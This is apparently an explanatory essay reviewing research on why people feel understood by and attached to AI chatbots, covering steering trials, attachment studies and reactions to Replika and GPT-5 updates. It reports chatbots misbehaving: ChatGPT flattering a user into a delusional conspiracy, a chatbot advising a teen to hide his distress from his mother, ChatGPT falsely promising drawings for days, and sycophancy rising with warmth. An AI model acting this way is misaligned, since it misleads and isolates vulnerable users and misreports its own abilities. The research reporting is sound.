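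That experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar followed the original script with 132 people in 2022, and the average rating was 5.7 on both machines. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original result may instead have been a fluke. She also points out that people today may assume that all computers are connected, and so may have been polite to both. Both of her averages are close to the "polite" rating from 1994, which fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

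The claim that everyone does this automatically, whatever their experience, now looks doubtful. In *One size fits all?*, a 2026 study of robots, participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards one another, which adds to the doubt. The failed replication doesn't show that people treat chatbots as mere tools, because the computer in the politeness experiment never called itself "I" or mentioned emotions, and chatbots do both constantly. But it does mean that the 1994 experiment isn't proof that Ruth can't help responding as she does.

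### The effect of being answered

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, psychologists who study close relationships, offered a simpler explanation in an influential model from the 1980s. They described intimacy as an exchange in which one person reveals something and the other responds. If the response fits what was revealed, the first person feels understood, valued and cared for. Ruth told the chatbot something she had been hiding from everyone at work. The reply was fitting, regardless of what produced it, because it took up her word "pretending" and asked about her mother.

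Some evidence suggests that talking about feelings helps people regardless of who they think is replying. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they believed they were talking to a program or to a person. A person wrote the replies in both cases, so the experiment isolates the effect of the belief but can't show that a program would have answered equally well.

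Believing that nobody is there may even help people feel understood. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) first asked 199 Americans what they expected of people and of AI. On a seven-point scale, participants rated people's capacity for empathy at 6.41 and AI's at 2.69. They also thought AI was much less likely than people to judge them.

In the first main experiment, 600 people imagined being late for work because of a traffic jam and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about how it made them feel, and then all heard the same comforting message. Half believed the message came from a colleague and half believed it came from an AI system. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid that the source of the message thought badly of them (*d* = −0.44). They also felt less stressed (−0.37) and less anxious (−0.57). *d* is the difference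 between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A second experiment, with 1,099 people, included a stranger from a support hotline. The AI label still reduced fear of judgement, so the effect didn't depend on having to face a colleague the next day. Raveendhran and Foulk found the same effect when people had real conversations about their own bad experiences. However, all the upsets were minor, and the researchers measured the effects immediately afterwards.

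These participants felt better partly because they thought there was less of a mind on the other side, which is nearly the opposite of projection. Ruth may find it easier to talk to a chatbot about her mother because she does not expect it to think she should be over it by now.

### Vague statements that feel personal

People can also feel understood by statements that would fit almost anybody. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them a description of their character. Every student got the same description, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book. It told them, for example, that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated the description's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists later called this the Barnum effect.

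The remark that it sounds lonely to hold it together all day for other people is somewhat like this. It would suit most people who say they are tired of pretending, and Ruth fills in the details from her own day. According to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), language models' sympathetic replies tend to follow a template, and people like them anyway. The Barnum effect may also explain why one participant thought Day, the companion with hidden goals, had noticed their wish not to go deeper.

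The Barnum effect cannot fully explain why people feel understood by a chatbot, because some of what it tells them would be false of most people. For example, it might work out from the carnations that Ruth went to the restaurant on Mother's Day. To find out how much such details matter, researchers could show users two replies, one written for them and one for somebody else in a similar situation. If users felt equally understood by both, the personal details would contribute little to that feeling.

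A general statement can also be true and comforting. Ruth may be lonely, and reading that may help her. She would be mistaken only if she took the remark as proof that the chatbot had understood something particular about her.

### When people know that a program wrote the reply

In many experiments, people rate sympathetic replies written by either a person or a program. The most informative ones vary the actual author and the stated author separately, so some people read a program's words believing a person wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak did this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

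The two effects can be written as a sum:

rating = *b* + *T* (if AI wrote the reply) − *L* (if the label says AI)

Here *b* is the rating for a human reply with a human label, *T* is the advantage of the AI's wording, and *L* is how much an AI label lowers the rating. This sum works only if the AI label lowers the rating of an AI reply about as much as that of a human reply. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared replies from a chatbot and from doctors and found that it did. Outside experiments most labels are accurate, so the overall difference in ratings between a chatbot and a person is *T* − *L*.

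Estimates of *T* are fairly consistent. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, readers gave human replies an average empathy rating of 3.71 and replies from three language models averages between 4.14 and 4.20, so *d* is between 0.37 and 0.45. In the comparison with doctors, *d* was 0.56. A 2026 analysis pooled 19 such results and found a *d* of 0.54, which means a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65 per cent of the time.

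The largest body of evidence on the label's effect is from Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some of them labelled as human. They found the replies with the human label more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Participants who suspected that AI had helped with a "human" reply rated it lower, although nobody had suggested this.

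Researchers disagree about whether the positive effect of an AI's wording is larger than the negative effect of labelling it as AI. In the experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people who were told the true source felt equally heard by AI and by humans, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports four experiments with 556 people, in which outside readers rated AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew the source.

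In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants in each round imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They then chose to receive a reply from a person or from AI, and always got the one they chose. Across three experiments with 543 people in total, they chose a person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. The preference for people is modest, but *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that it persists even when people have to wait for a human reply.

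The AI's advantage depends heavily on who writes the human replies. In the first two of these experiments, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by between 0.8 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies other raters had found highly empathic, and the lead shrank to about 0.2 points. The humans in these studies are also typically strangers who write a single reply, unlike Ruth's sister, who remembers their mother's garden and can visit on Sunday.

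### What the experiments imply about projection

People seem to respond to both what a reply says and what they believe about its source. Learning that a program wrote the reply weakens the feeling of being understood, which wouldn't happen if the feeling depended only on the words. But some of the feeling remains. If projection were the whole explanation, the feeling should disappear, unless people ignored what they had learned.

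The AI label also lowers ratings most where the critics' case is strongest, on expressions of shared feeling and care, which most people believe a program cannot have. On average, then, participants distinguish quite sensibly between understanding and caring. In the comparison with doctors, participants gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies they believed a doctor had written. They were wrong about the author only because the researchers had misled them.

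People can also rate a chatbot's replies as empathetic without believing that it has feelings. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 2025 study, quotes a 20-year-old man whose father had died. ChatGPT's replies seemed to him like those of someone who really cared, but it also felt as if no human was behind them, and he opened up more because he didn't feel like a burden. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot*, a 2026 study of a chatbot for coping with stress, one participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, while another knew that the messages were automated and still found them kind.

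One result fits projection better. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' study thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, though ChatGPT writes a reply in seconds. The ratings don't show whether participants meant only that the replies looked thorough or imagined something trying hard to help them.

Averages can also hide a minority who do believe that a program cares about them, and a single reply from a stranger is a poor model of a companion someone talks to every night. So although these experiments count against the claim that people feel understood only because they project, they don't show that projection is rare among people who become attached.

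### Anxious and avoidant users

Attachment theory first described how infants bond with their caregivers. Psychologists later extended it to adults, in whom they measure two tendencies. People high in attachment anxiety worry about being abandoned and want a lot of reassurance. People high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness and prefer to rely on themselves. A chatbot might suit either group, since it is always available and requires no intimacy in return.

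In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Washington with 168 frequent users aged 18 to 25. Participants answered twelve questions about their romantic relationships and eleven about ChatGPT. Three of the ChatGPT questions measured emotional engagement by asking whether users found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, felt relief afterwards, and felt emotionally understood.

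| Experience of ChatGPT | Attachment anxiety (β) | Attachment avoidance (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional engagement | 0.43 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Trust in its information | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Feeling more capable | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| Changes in behaviour | 0.19 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Worry about relying on it | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

Among users of the same age and gender who used ChatGPT equally often, those who were one standard deviation more anxious scored on average 0.43 standard deviations higher on engagement (β = 0.43), a substantial association. Avoidant users trusted ChatGPT slightly less but were no less emotionally engaged.

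Some of the measures are narrower than they sound. The measure of trust was a single question about whether ChatGPT gives accurate information, and two of the three questions about behaviour concerned users' writing style and how they communicate at work. The questions themselves may also account for part of the link with anxiety. Someone who worries that people will leave her may well find confiding easier with ChatGPT "than with people" because she finds people difficult, not because she finds ChatGPT especially understanding. Wang and colleagues emphasise that anxious users were no more worried about depending on ChatGPT, but the evidence for this is weak because the estimate for worry was about the same as the one for changes in behaviour, only less certain.

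The researchers also analysed 19,930 messages from participants who had shared their chat histories. Users who were more anxious wrote more emotional words (a correlation of 0.31) and used "I" and "me" more often (0.28), even though most of the messages in a sample the researchers read were about homework or looking things up. A few were more personal, such as "Can you please love me?" A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between users, so nobody could reliably identify anxious users from these word counts. However, a model trained on users' approval could learn to treat people differently based on quite rough guesses.

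These findings are correlations. Anxiety may lead people to confide in ChatGPT, or something else, such as a recent break-up, may increase both. The study also doesn't show that anxious people find chatbots familiar, since they may just like having something that always answers.

### Familiar stories

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), who study narrative at the University of Bergen, suggest another kind of familiarity in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* They argue that chatbots draw users into stories that everyone already knows. In improvised theatre, performers follow a rule called "yes, and", accepting whatever a partner invents and adding to it. Good improvisers also create tension. Roine and colleagues think that chatbots follow a rule closer to "yes, and yes", agreeing at every step and continuing a well-known plot in which the user has a flattering role. They call this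 affirmative narration.

Their most detailed example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When Brooks pointed out that he had not finished high school, it named Leonardo da Vinci and Michael Faraday, which made him the lone inventor in the story. When he asked what the discovery was good for, ChatGPT told him that the mathematics could break the encryption that protects computer systems and that he had to warn people, and the story became a thriller. When the authorities didn't answer him, it said that a security agency was probably watching him, and the thriller became a conspiracy. Each time he had doubts, the next plot gave him a reason to go on.

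An older case shows how much the user contributes to what a chatbot says. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose talked for two hours with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asking about its feelings and secret wishes. After he told it that he trusted it and liked it, it said it loved him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to acting like a search engine. A language model continues the text it is given, and a conversation about a machine's secret wishes resembles a lot of science fiction.

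Roine and colleagues also discuss lawsuits over several ChatGPT users' deaths by suicide. In one complaint, the chatbot advises a 16-year-old against telling his mother about his pain. They see a plot in which a misunderstood young person has only one loyal friend, and note that "I'm here" recurs in all the conversations these complaints quote. Ruth's chatbot used the same words and added that she didn't have to pretend with it. This could be an ordinary kindness or the start of a story in which nobody else understands her. It would help to know whether the chatbot later encourages her to call her sister.

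This is close reading of a few extreme cases, and in the lawsuits the families' lawyers chose the excerpts. It shows how a conversation can go wrong, but not how often. Roine and colleagues say that the same mechanisms are present in every conversation with such chatbots, but their method cannot establish that. One of their own cases is evidence against it. Brooks escaped from his delusion after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him that he had been taken in by a convincing but false story. Post-training also made Claude more willing to tell an isolated user that it was worried about her, which breaks the rule of "yes, and yes".

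### Familiar people

A chatbot may also remind someone of a particular person. In transference, patients carry feelings from earlier relationships over to a therapist, and in the 1990s the psychologist Susan Andersen and her colleagues found something similar outside therapy. Students described people important to them and later read about a stranger who shared some traits with one of those people. They tended to "remember" other traits of the familiar person that the description hadn't mentioned, and they liked the stranger more if they liked the person he resembled.

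These experiments were about human strangers, but a chatbot seems a good candidate for the same process because it has no past of its own to contradict what a user reads into it. If Ruth's mother used to say "I'm here" in just that way, the words may affect Ruth more than they would someone else, even if she doesn't believe the program is anything like her mother.

Some clinicians and commentators compare chatbots with people who idealise a partner because they are afraid of being left. Such a person may tell a new partner within days that nobody has ever understood them so well, take up the partner's interests and agree with everything the partner says. Psychiatrists associate borderline personality disorder with desperate efforts to avoid abandonment and with relationships that swing between idealising someone and despising them. Those who make the comparison say that people who have lived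 with someone who idealises them in this way will recognise the chatbot's manner.

Murkett makes a related comparison in *ChatGPT is a narcissist*, a column for the British magazine the Spectator. She describes her husband asking ChatGPT for technical drawings of a garage conversion. For days it thanked him for holding it accountable and promised that the drawings were coming, before admitting that it couldn't make them. Narcissistic personality disorder involves a sense of superiority and a need for admiration, but the behavior she describes is closer to a desperate wish to please. The comparison with a partner who fears being left fits her story better than narcissism does.

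The comparison has some merit. Both the partner and the chatbot may praise someone before they could know her well, and both may give way when they ought to disagree, so she can learn little about herself from their praise. Someone who grew up with a parent like this might notice the pattern sooner than Ruth would, or might find it comfortable because affection has always sounded that way to them.

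The comparison is much weaker as an account of the chatbot. A person who idealises a partner out of fear is suffering, but there is no good evidence that a chatbot fears Ruth will leave. Training on people's approval better explains why chatbots flatter, since it would produce flattery whether or not the model feared anything. A shop assistant on commission also flatters people to keep them, and we can explain that without a diagnosis. Chatbots also seldom turn on the people they have praised, though this reversal is central to the disorder. People with the diagnosis also differ from one another, and many would reasonably object to seeing it used as an insult for software.

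Researchers could test the separate claim about users by showing the same set of conversations, some more flattering than others, to people who have had such a partner or parent and to people who haven't, and asking how familiar, pleasant and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. Murkett offers no evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues measured how anxious users were in their own relationships, not how their partners or parents had treated them, so their results don't settle it either.

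## Does a chatbot that seeks closeness make people attached to it?

A person's history may make her more likely to grow attached to a chatbot, but the company decides how strongly the chatbot seeks closeness. Researchers call a chatbot relationship-seeking when it builds closeness, for example by claiming feelings, talking about itself or acting as though it has a personal stake in the user. If Ruth becomes attached to such a chatbot, she can't tell whether its behaviour is the reason. Lonely people may choose warmer chatbots, and they might have become attached to almost anything that answered them. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a warm or a cold chatbot.

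### One model in five versions

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They recruited 2,028 adults to match the UK population in age, gender and race. The participants talked to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

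The researchers steered the model's internal activity towards or away from seeking closeness, varying the strength, λ, to create five versions of the same model. At λ = 1 it joked, disclosed things about itself, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer as λ rose, while its replies stayed about equally coherent.

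The researchers steered the model instead of telling it to be warm or cold, because users can persuade a chatbot to depart from its instructions. When a simulated user asked for a different manner halfway through a test, models following written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model moved less than a quarter of a point.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and randomly chose whether the model received notes on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions about a month later. Because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, comparisons between these two groups are weaker than comparisons between the five versions. About 91 per cent of those who started the month of conversations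 finished it, and people were no more likely to drop out of one version than another.

### What the warmer versions changed

The main results compare the two warmer versions with the two colder ones:

| What participants rated from 0 to 100 | Warmer versions minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
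| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The researchers call the sadness "separation distress" and treat it as their core measure of attachment. Because they assigned the versions at random, participants' loneliness or history can't explain these differences. A chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it, at least by these measures.

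The effect is moderate. Average scores for sadness and for feeling understood were between about 42 and 50 across all versions, so a typical participant neither agreed nor disagreed much with the statement about feeling sad. The 6-point gap is also between warm versions and deliberately cold ones. Some of it may be due to the cold versions putting people off, and people may be less than 6 points sadder to leave a warm chatbot than an ordinary one.

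Making the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, steering the model from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5, a wider range than participants saw, raised its sycophancy score from 37 to 89 per cent. Anthropic found something similar when it strengthened the "loving" pattern in Claude. The trial therefore can't show how much of the attachment came from the chatbot's claimed feelings and shows of interest rather than from its agreeing with people.

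Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot was warmer. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. Ruth might well like being asked about her mother but be put off by a chatbot that said its own mother had died.

The warmer versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. After a month, participants with the warmer versions rated how conscious AI assistants seem 11 points higher than those with the colder versions, and rated the likelihood that AI really is conscious or has feelings about 5 points higher. Most people still thought AI has no consciousness or feelings. After a single session, the groups' beliefs about whether AI really is conscious did not differ significantly. Critics who say users project a mind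 onto the chatbot are partly right, but how much people project depends on how the chatbot behaves.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" something, the pleasure it gives, from "wanting" it, the pull towards having it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker may badly want a cigarette that she will hardly enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar separation with chatbots. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by sadness at the end of each week.

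Much as expected, people's preference for the warmer versions shrank over time. They found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warmer versions, and about half from people growing to like the colder ones. This matters for how developers train chatbots, because raters who judge a single reply are judging warmth when it is most appealing.

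The evidence on wanting is less clear. Participants' reported sadness that the week's conversations had finished rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. But most of the rise came in the last week. Until then, participants knew the chatbot would be back on Monday. In the last week they were losing it for good, so the same question meant something different. They were also losing paid work at £12 an hour, but this was true for every version, so it can't explain the differences between them.

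By contrast, people's sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. People in a deepening friendship would normally expect to feel better understood over time.

The researchers then sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45 per cent. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person will show this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one more for every 11 people, or about 9 points, when they compared people who talked about their emotions to a warmer version with people who discussed policy with a colder one. But the sorting used only the direction of each change, so it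 would count someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly, though few people would call her dependent.

Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish straight away. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, but 44 per cent of participants did so. Their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 for those who finished straight away. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, goodbyes were also common with the coldest version, so the warmer and colder versions did not differ significantly overall. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness.

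### No lasting benefit, and little effect of memory

People's mood was slightly better after talking to a warmer version than after talking to a colder one, by 2.5 points, and this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the warmer versions had made no discernible difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection or general well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to detect a small average effect.

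After a month, people who had discussed their emotions with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, but the policy group was better off than those people. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations didn't hurt people but may have taken time they could have spent on something better. That explanation depends on the comparison with people who talked to the chatbot once, which wasn't randomized. The participants also came from the general population, and the model wasn't trained as a therapist, so the trial can't rule out that a warm chatbot helps someone like Ruth, who is grieving and has told nobody else.

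Memory made surprisingly little difference, though participants noticed it. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose chatbot had notes averaged 84 and the rest averaged 33. The notes did not make people like the chatbot more or improve their health, but they made it seem slightly more like a friend (3 points). Even among chatbots without notes, the warmer ones seemed to remember more than the colder ones, by 13 points. Much of Ruth's impression that her chatbot knows her may therefore come from its tone, even if she credits the notes it has kept about the garden.

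### How common such chatbots are

Before the trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 participants how they used AI. A third had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. General assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for 68 per cent of this use, and apps sold as companions for 5 per cent. Rules that covered only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use.

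The researchers also gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score how relationship-seeking the replies were. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like their steered Llama at λ = 0.28, which is more than halfway from its usual manner to the level at which people became most attached. However, only one model judged the replies, it scored single replies rather than whole conversations, and the data stop in 2025. Companies can also reverse the trend, and OpenAI reportedly made GPT-5 colder than the model it replaced.

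### A trial in which warmth did not increase dependence

The results of an earlier trial seem to conflict with this. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

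Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who talked to the engaging voice ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, and those who talked to the neutral voice fell in between. If warmth causes attachment, the engaging voice should have produced the most dependence.

There are several ways to reconcile the two trials. The typed version of ChatGPT was already warm in this trial. A classifier found empathetic responses in 47 per cent of its messages, compared with 43 per cent of those in the engaging voice and 29 per cent of those in the neutral voice. Dependence was also low, which left little for any version to change. After the first week, participants averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 that measured distress at separation and need for the chatbot. Comparing people who spent equal time may also hide part of the effect. People chose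 to spend about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes typing, and if warmth makes people dependent by keeping them talking, holding time equal removes that part of the effect.

Commentators often cite another result from this trial, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the time people spent talking to it was not randomly assigned, so someone whose friends had moved away during the month might have talked to ChatGPT more because she was lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, caused the slight average fall in loneliness.

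Fang and colleagues also asked participants at the end how they saw the chatbot. Those who thought it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised their emotions and showed concern tended to socialise more with other people. The associations are small, and the researchers present them as hypotheses to test. Still, they suggest that believing a chatbot understands you may have different effects from believing it feels for you.

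### Loneliness after an evening and after a year

Companions do better in some short experiments. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, summarises research in which a brief chat with a companion eased loneliness about as much as a conversation with a person. These experiments can show cause because researchers decided who talked to what, but they measured how people felt shortly afterwards, so they don't show whether the relief lasts.

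Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots can't show even that. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the app. Replika may have helped them, but the survey doesn't show how lonely they would have been without it, and students who found it useless had probably stopped using it.

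Researchers who follow people for longer report less encouraging results. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and that people who did so tended to be lonelier afterwards. Knowing which came first helps identify the cause, but a third factor can still cause both. For example, a person whose marriage is slowly failing might start confiding in a chatbot and feel much lonelier six months later, even if the chatbot didn't contribute.

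In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use the companion app Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to still do so, and had come to use it more for companionship and tell it more about themselves. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

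The researchers interpret this as displacement, with time on the chatbot replacing time with people. They may be right, but they measured chatbot use, time with people and final well-being all in the second survey, so people who had lost touch with friends for other reasons might have turned to Character.AI to fill the time. Involvement at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end once the researchers accounted for starting well-being and later use. The indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of involvement.

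Drop-out adds to the uncertainty, because 63 per cent of the original users did not answer the second survey. In an invented example, 600 heavy users and 600 light users start the year, and at the end half of each group are unhappy. The unhappy heavy users still use the app, and half of them answer the survey. The happy heavy users have stopped, and a quarter of them answer. Light users answer 37 per cent of the time, however they feel. The researchers would hear from 150 unhappy and 75 happy heavy users, and from 111 of each among the light users. Two thirds of the heavy users would seem unhappy, compared with half of the light users, even though the app had harmed nobody.

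The bias could equally run the other way. If the users who were harmed most were too unwell or ashamed to reply, the real harm would be greater than the survey suggests. The 439 who replied included 108 who had stopped using Character.AI, but the researchers can't know how the 743 who didn't reply were doing.

### Grief when a companion changes

It would be unethical to make people love a chatbot and then take it away to see what happens, but companies sometimes do this by accident. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Replika removed erotic role play for users everywhere, and companions that had flirted with people for months began answering, "let's change the subject".

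De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60 a day. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 in total, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. Mood did not change in a similar way in the same weeks of the previous year, or around another Replika update.

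Some of these users were angry customers, and 321 posts after the update mentioned refunds. But when two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad, in 40 of them the user blamed the sadness on losing the companion altogether. About seven weeks after the change, Replika let users who had joined before it restore their original companions.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with ChatGPT, which was not sold as a companion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later paper by De Freitas's team, which compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the months around the Replika change and around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users of both said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

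Losing a chatbot can also mean losing a tool. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study of posts by people campaigning for OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. About 27 per cent showed signs of a personal bond, such as giving the model a name, and about 13 per cent complained of losing something they depended on for work. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence from beyond these two companies, in a study of 30 disruptions to companion apps. Immediately after the disruptions, Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and thoughts of suicide.

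To test what causes such reactions, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users expected to mourn at a level of 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, and 51 if it turned cold and rejected them, or 39 if they could then switch back to the old version. In another experiment, users imagined that an improvement let their companion talk to thousands of people at once, and that it was deeply in love with more than 600 of them. They expected to mourn at a level of 40. These are guesses about imaginary updates, but the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, and the results fit the posts.

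People can form strong bonds with a chatbot. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favourite car or app, but less than losing a pet. The researchers found both groups through Replika's online communities, which attract its most devoted users, so these results don't describe the average person who has tried the app.

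Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 discussions on the main Reddit forum for Character.AI and found people reporting both emotional attachment and embarrassment. Forum posts are better evidence of what kinds of experience people have than of how common those experiences are. The paper describes users as both directors and performers, who shape the character they are talking to while playing a part themselves. Users can therefore become attached to something they have made, as a novelist may grieve for a character she kills off.

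The grief shows that a company can hurt people by changing a product they have bonded with, but not that the chatbot's efforts to be close created the bond. The users had chosen the chatbot, and many of them may have been lonely already. De Freitas told Boles he suspects the cause is a combination of the users' circumstances and the design of the apps.

### Are these bonds attachment?

According to attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone seeks to be near them, turns to them for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), feels safe enough because of them to explore (a "secure base"), and is distressed when separated from them. In psychology, then, attachment means more than fondness or frequent use. For example, a child at a playground uses her father as a secure base when she runs off to the slide and looks back at him, and as a safe haven when she returns to him after a fall.

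Dolan describes a 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues judged 12 studies of robots and chatbots by these four criteria. They concluded that people do form meaningful bonds with such systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also complain that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences. In an earlier review, *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon examined 30 studies of people and robots and found that researchers rarely based their work on attachment theory.

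The review has weaknesses. Impram and Szabo's team had lost the records of their original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which they say is not exhaustive. Twelve studies that failed to test for attachment also can't show that people aren't attached. But the criteria are useful, and it is worth applying them to the larger studies:

| Study | Seeking closeness | Safe haven | Secure base | Distress at separation |
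|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Plans to seek AI companionship | Wish to discuss problems with it | Not measured | One weekly question, and the choice to say goodbye |
| Fang and colleagues | Time spent, above a required minimum | Signs of support-seeking in messages | Not measured | Part of the dependence scale |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Not measured directly | Being able to count on it "when things go wrong" | Not measured | Expected mourning, and posts after a real change |
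| Zhang and colleagues | How much people used it | Use for companionship, and self-disclosure | Not measured | Not reported |

Distress at separation has the best evidence. Several of these studies touch on the safe haven, but they mostly measure what people would like or expect, and the real test is whom people turn to when they are upset. None of them measures the secure base, although this criterion would most clearly separate a helpful bond from a harmful one. Julie, the Replika user who mowed her lawn and told Navi about it afterwards, seems to have used him as a secure base. Researchers could test for this in Ruth by checking whether she is more willing to join a bereavement group or ring her sister after talking to the chatbot.

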